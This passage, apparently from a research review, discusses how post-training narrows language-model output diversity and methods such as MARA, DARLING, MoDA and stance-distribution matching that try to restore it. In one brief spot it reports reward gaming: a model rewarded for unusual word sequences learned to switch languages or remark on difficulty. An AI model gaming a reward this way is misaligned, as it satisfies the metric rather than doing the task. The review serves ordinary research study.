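| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

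The Think lineage lost most of its diversity in SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teacher models, whose answers probably covered a narrow range. That left little diversity for DPO to remove, whereas DPO removed much more from the Instruct lineage. The two lineages ended up with almost the same diversity.

The table's comparison between Think and Instruct is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first round had removed. The recovery fits the idea that broader data helps preserve diversity, but retraining a model that has already lost diversity is different from training a fresh one on broad data.

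Most of the lost variety was in meaning. In story writing, Think's Sentence-BERT diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its n-gram diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. In the 2023 summaries, both wording and content had become less varied.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning was narrowing Think's final answers. They suppressed the reasoning and report that diversity did not recover on any task. But their detailed scores do show a recovery in summarization, where the final Think model's diversity score on Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Its win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the recovered variety may have been bad summaries. Diversity scores changed little on most other tasks.

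The 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but did not measure the base model's diversity, so it could not show how much SFT had already removed. On the same kind of Reddit posts, Olmo's Instruct lineage lost 24% of the base model's diversity in SFT and 19% in DPO. SFT probably removed less in the 2023 models, because they learned from summaries by many Reddit users instead of two AI teachers. Kirk and colleagues note that the SFT model's variety of wording was close to the maximum.

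Other work supports the idea that SFT copies the diversity of its data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt match, or their expected similarity when exact matches are too strict. They prove that

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model),

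where C is the collision probability. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns its data closely enough must also learn how varied the data is.

They then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of people. With enough data, the rates of all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, SFT moved models toward the human level of variety, both those that started out more varied than people and those that started out less varied. By the same logic, SFT on two teachers' answers would produce a model about as narrow as those teachers.

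Preference data can have a narrowing effect too. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favor answers that a base model finds more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model would learn this taste for the typical, and the formula for the optimal policy shows what would follow. If the reward includes a bonus of α log π_ref(y), the ratio between two otherwise equal answers becomes

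[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)]^(1 + α/β).

When α and β are both 0.05, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Here the bias comes from the data and the objective amplifies it, so the two explanations are compatible.

The Olmo results also can't rule out RLHF as a cause of lower diversity, because no lineage went through the kind of RLHF that Kirk and colleagues studied. The reinforcement learning was RLVR and had no KL penalty. DPO is the closest stage, since it has the same optimal policy as RLHF, and it removed 23% of the base model's diversity in Instruct. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this is hard to interpret because most of its variants improved little, and a model that has changed little would be expected to keep its diversity. These variants solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared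 with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and an AI judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's.

### How much of the loss is bad answers

A base model's 16 answers to a math problem may vary mainly because many of them are wrong in different ways. Training that removes these errors will lower the diversity score without making the answers less useful. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a loss of useful diversity by computing diversity both for all the answers and for only the correct ones.

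On the grade-school math problems, the diversity score for all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70% as large as the first, so most of the loss remains when incorrect answers are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues calculate that real narrowing accounts for 57% to 64% of the loss in math, 83% in following formatting instructions, 38% on one coding test (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval). The MBPP figure is doubtful, since their scores for the final Think model imply about 65%.

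A problem counts toward the second score only if the model gets at least two of its 16 answers right, so the base model's score comes from fewer and probably easier problems than Think's. The method also doesn't work for stories or contested questions, which have no correct answer and where variety matters most. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while an AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

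Less variety among correct answers can still be a disadvantage. Developers sometimes use majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. This works better when the answers don't all repeat the same mistake. On algebra problems, RL-Zero's math variant and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first try. Majority voting added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 for Think.

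*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines quality and variety in one measure, "effective semantic diversity". In its simplest form, this is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose two models each write 16 programs. If four of the first model's programs run and all four do different things, it scores 4/16, or 0.25. If 14 of the second model's programs run but they do only seven different things, it scores 7/16, or 0.44. The second model scores higher, despite repeating itself more, because it gives the user seven different working programs to choose from instead of four.

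One study compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs for all test inputs. For stories, an AI judge rated quality and similarity. Models trained on preferences had higher effective diversity, which reflects both quality and variety, than base or SFT models for both programs and stories. Their valid programs were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that their effective diversity was still higher.

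The bar for programs is low, since even a useless program counts as valid if it runs. The pairwise version of the measure, which Shypula and colleagues introduced to handle varying numbers of valid programs, counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that writes eight identical working programs and eight broken ones would therefore score 0.53, while one that writes 16 identical working programs would score 0. The story version avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both.

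Removing bad answers is a weaker explanation for the fall in diversity among the summaries in the 2023 study. Human judges preferred the SFT model's Reddit summaries to the references 40% of the time, so many of them must have been acceptable. Kirk and colleagues did not measure diversity among the good summaries separately. But if removing bad summaries explained most of the fall, the good SFT summaries of each post must already have been nearly identical, which is unlikely because a post can have several good summaries.

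## Whether both can be kept, and what that means for alignment training

Kirk and colleagues suspected that some tradeoff between generalization and diversity is unavoidable, but that current methods fall short of the Pareto frontier, where a model can't gain on one property without losing on the other. If so, a better method could improve both. They suggested getting closer to the frontier either by making SFT models perform better or by making RLHF models' outputs more varied.

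In the meantime, they favor RLHF for chatbots, where unfamiliar inputs are common, and suggest SFT for story writing, red teaming and rejection sampling (drawing many answers and discarding the bad ones). Best-of-N takes more compute to run, but it may do better where the reward model generalizes very well. Toxicity may be one such case, since recognizing toxic text is probably easier than never writing any.

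Whether SFT is a good choice for variety depends on the demonstrations. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on narrow data can itself remove much of a model's diversity. Improving SFT is also hard. Hou and colleagues got SFT to match reinforcement learning, but mostly by using answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

Some tradeoff between quality and diversity is unavoidable when one answer is even slightly better than the rest, because a model gets the highest average quality by always giving that answer, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike. But when several answers are nearly as good, as with summaries or stories, varying them lowers average quality very little. We don't yet know whether training can produce a model that varies its good answers and still does well on unfamiliar inputs. A method that improves quality and diversity only on familiar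 inputs solves only part of this problem.

### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Under the usual objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. MARA gives the less likely answer a bonus just large enough to make the two equally likely. It works on one batch of answers at a time:

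1. The policy writes answers, and a reward model or automatic check scores them.
2. A threshold τ separates good answers from the rest. In math, the reward for a correct answer can serve as the threshold. Where rewards have no natural cutoff, an upper percentile of the batch's scores can replace it.
3. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the "anchor", z.
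4. Each good answer y gets a new reward, R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]. The other answers keep their scores.
5. Training continues as usual with the new rewards.

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β). For a good answer, the new reward turns this into

π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β),

which is the same for every good y. Take the two correct solutions from the earlier example, which start at 30% and 3% and end up at about 91–9 under ordinary training. With β = 0.05, MARA gives the rarer one a bonus of 0.05 · log(10), or about 0.12, and aims for 50–50.

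The new reward erases differences in quality above the threshold. If the anchor scores 0.8 and a rarer answer scores 0.95, MARA is designed to make them equally common, so a threshold that is too low would promote mediocre answers. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with ten good phrasings would get ten times the probability of an idea with one. An answer that the policy never samples can't receive a bonus.

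GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and they report more diversity with no loss in quality. That result doesn't compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The theory doesn't either, because it describes the best policy for one prompt at a time and makes no prediction about prompts outside the training data.

### Rewarding answers that differ

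A more direct approach is to reward the model for variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels groups those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward, so an answer must be both good and different from the others to earn a high reward.

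Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They compared DARLING with GRPO, which rewarded quality alone. NoveltyBench counts how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt.

| Model | Further training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
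| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and diversity, so ordinary GRPO did not achieve the best possible tradeoff between them. However, DARLING also stopped normalizing advantages, and GRPO without normalization reached a win rate of 52.6% on the smaller model. More than half of DARLING's quality advantage there came from removing normalization rather than from the diversity reward. Removing normalization from GRPO raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so normalization explains little of the diversity loss in this setting. This result is also relevant to whether normalization reduced diversity in the 2023 study.

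The choice of diversity measure also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences in math training, the model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. With the classifier instead, DARLING outperformed GRPO in competition math. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 3.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts was 7.6 points higher.

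These tests give partial evidence about generalization. The evaluation and training prompts came from different datasets, and the smaller model's creative-writing rating rose from 659 under GRPO to 905 under DARLING, although Li and colleagues had not specifically trained it on creative writing. But they did not report the generalization gap, and WildChat covers such a wide range of requests that it's hard to tell how unfamiliar the test prompts were.

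*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) includes a test that it describes as out of domain. Its method, MoDA, uses mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. During training, the model answers each prompt six times under six system prompts, "You are role 1" through "You are role 6". An answer earns a diversity reward only if it clears a quality threshold, set for each prompt from the original model's answers. The reward depends on the answer's distance to the most similar of the other five, so one unusual answer can't make up for five identical ones. Penalties discourage excessive length and changes of language.

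When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. The out-of-domain test, HypoBench, asks for hypotheses that could explain a dataset. The model's Sentence-BERT diversity score on this test rose from 0.14 to 0.55, while its quality score fell from 4.03 to 3.80. On a second scientific task, proposing a future paper, diversity barely rose and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. In creative writing, both scores rose on NoveltyBench. These results are for a version that answers directly. When the model reasoned first, its NoveltyBench diversity tripled but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

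The researchers also report that average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. They measured accuracy without role prompts but diversity with them, so the two gains apply to different ways of using the model. Two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for more than 80% of the accuracy improvement. The role prompts also make this a different kind of diversity from the one in the 2023 study, which sampled repeatedly from a single prompt. Training still contributed a good deal, since MoDA's diversity score was 77% higher than that of the original model with role prompts added.

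### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, address the loss of diversity caused by SFT. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found that story variety increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning on more examples reduced diversity further. Asking an instruction-tuned model for several different stories at once increased diversity, but not to the level of the base models.

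Their method separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each document comes with a short annotation that lists features such as its topic, domain and main entities. During SFT, the model sees the prompt, an annotation and the answer, but training corrects only its predictions of the answer. When someone later uses the model, it first writes an annotation and then an answer to match. If z is the annotation, the intended distribution of answers is

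P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z),

where R is the varied choice of subject learned in pretraining and Q is the skill at answering learned in SFT.

On the story benchmark, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. Excluding annotations from the correction doesn't freeze the weights that produce them, so SFT could still change R indirectly, but the result suggests that SFT leaves much of R intact. The method requires a developer to annotate documents and change pretraining, so it can't be used on most existing models. The main comparison is with SFT on diversity and quality, and it doesn't test whether a model can keep the OOD advantage of RLHF, since the method doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

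The DARLING and MoDA results support the second half of Kirk and colleagues' guess, that better methods can improve on current ones. A direct test of the first half would be to train a summarizer on Reddit posts with one of these rewards, then measure both win rate and per-input diversity on news articles.

### Narrowing as an aim of alignment

Developers want some narrowing. A model that refuses to help build a bomb 15 times out of 16 is more varied than one that always refuses, but worse. But training may also suppress answers that some users legitimately want. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore separates a model's default behavior from its in-context steerability, its ability to adopt a perspective when the prompt asks for it. An assistant may reasonably suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it switches when told that the user is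 vegan. If steerability survived training, low diversity would matter less, because people could ask for the alternatives.

The experiment used CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite ends, or "poles", of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model toward each pole of each dimension, for 12 runs. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, from training.

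As training went on, the models increasingly chose the trained pole by default. Under SFT, they chose it on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. The shift was about as strong for work and family as for topics that appeared in training, and it also appeared when models answered in their own words. In this case, good generalization spreads the narrowing, because a model that learns to favor individualist answers on some topics favors them on others too.

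The models also became harder to steer toward the opposite pole. The steering prompt described a pole as a principle and told the model to follow it even if it would otherwise recommend something else. At first the models were highly steerable in both directions, but with enough training they chose the trained pole's answer whichever pole the prompt named. Some could still argue for the opposing view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, but this ability later declined too.

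With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. In the 2023 sweep, by contrast, a stronger penalty reduced diversity. The results may differ because each question had only two answers, so Dierking and colleagues could calculate the RLHF objective exactly instead of estimating it from sampled text. This eliminated sampling noise, which may have affected the 2023 runs.

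SFT produced both the shift in defaults and the loss of steerability in all three models, so neither effect requires reinforcement learning. In all the main runs, every training example favored the same pole. Developers of real chatbots combine many values and objectives, and Dierking and colleagues don't present their models as representative of deployed systems. The experiment shows what strong one-sided pressure can do, but it doesn't measure how much of that pressure ordinary training applies.

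### Restoring perspectives after or during training

A model that fails to follow a steering prompt may be unable to tell which answer fits the requested view, or it may know and still choose the other. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the models a description of a pole and asked which of two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test. On a smaller set, the model recognized the right answer but did not give it when told to.

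They then took Llama models whose steerability had fallen close to zero and trained them only on recognition questions. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability exceeded 90% on held-out questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. This shows that steerability took little training to restore, and that a developer can keep a firm default without giving it up. It doesn't prove that failed recognition caused the loss, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and the models may have carried over what they learned from one to the other.

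For questions where the default itself should include several views, Dierking and colleagues propose a third term in the RLHF objective:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, q is a target mix chosen by the developer, and λ sets how strongly training enforces it. For a single prompt, they prove that the best mix is proportional to

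p_RLHF^(1 − α) · q^α, with α = λ/(λ + β),

where p_RLHF is the mix that RLHF alone would produce. If RLHF alone would give a 99–1 split and the target is 50–50, setting λ equal to β gives about 91–9, and setting it nine times higher gives about 61–39. Within each perspective, the probabilities of individual answers keep the proportions they would have under RLHF. The method can therefore bring back a missing viewpoint, but the model may express that viewpoint in nearly the same words each time.

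The practical version, stance-distribution matching, relaxes the target further. One AI judge decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates where each answer falls between the poles. Training then pools the ratings from all those prompts and compares their distribution with the target. A model could meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the prompts and the other side on the rest, which would leave per-input diversity at zero. Dierking and colleagues consider this acceptable because they care about how often each perspective appears across a model's use.

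In two preliminary tests, the method moved a Llama model toward the rewarded end of one dimension while bringing its mix of answers on another dimension closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose the target mix and whether the method preserves steerability.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Outside controlled experiments, the evidence on whether chatbots' answers are becoming less diverse is mixed. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 language models with Google search results collected on January 1, 2026. They asked each model about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. Software split the answers into 70 million factual claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The diversity score is the exponential of the entropy of the distribution of claims across these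 groups, which equals the number of distinct, equally common claims that would have the same entropy.

Every model scored lower on diversity than the search results. GPT-5 came closest, with 2,621 against 3,110, which makes search 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, but the scores imply about 16%. The real gap is probably larger, because the search baseline used at most 40 pages per topic and its sample captured less of the full range of claims.

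Diversity rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved most over the previous generation. Giving models search results also raised their diversity scores, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Still, in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested frontier models in two domains and found that they often gave the same few standard answers when many were valid.

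The Copenhagen comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because Wright and colleagues tested models after instruction tuning and did not compare the same model before and after RLHF. Successive model generations also differ in their pretraining data and other training methods, any of which could have widened or narrowed the range of claims.
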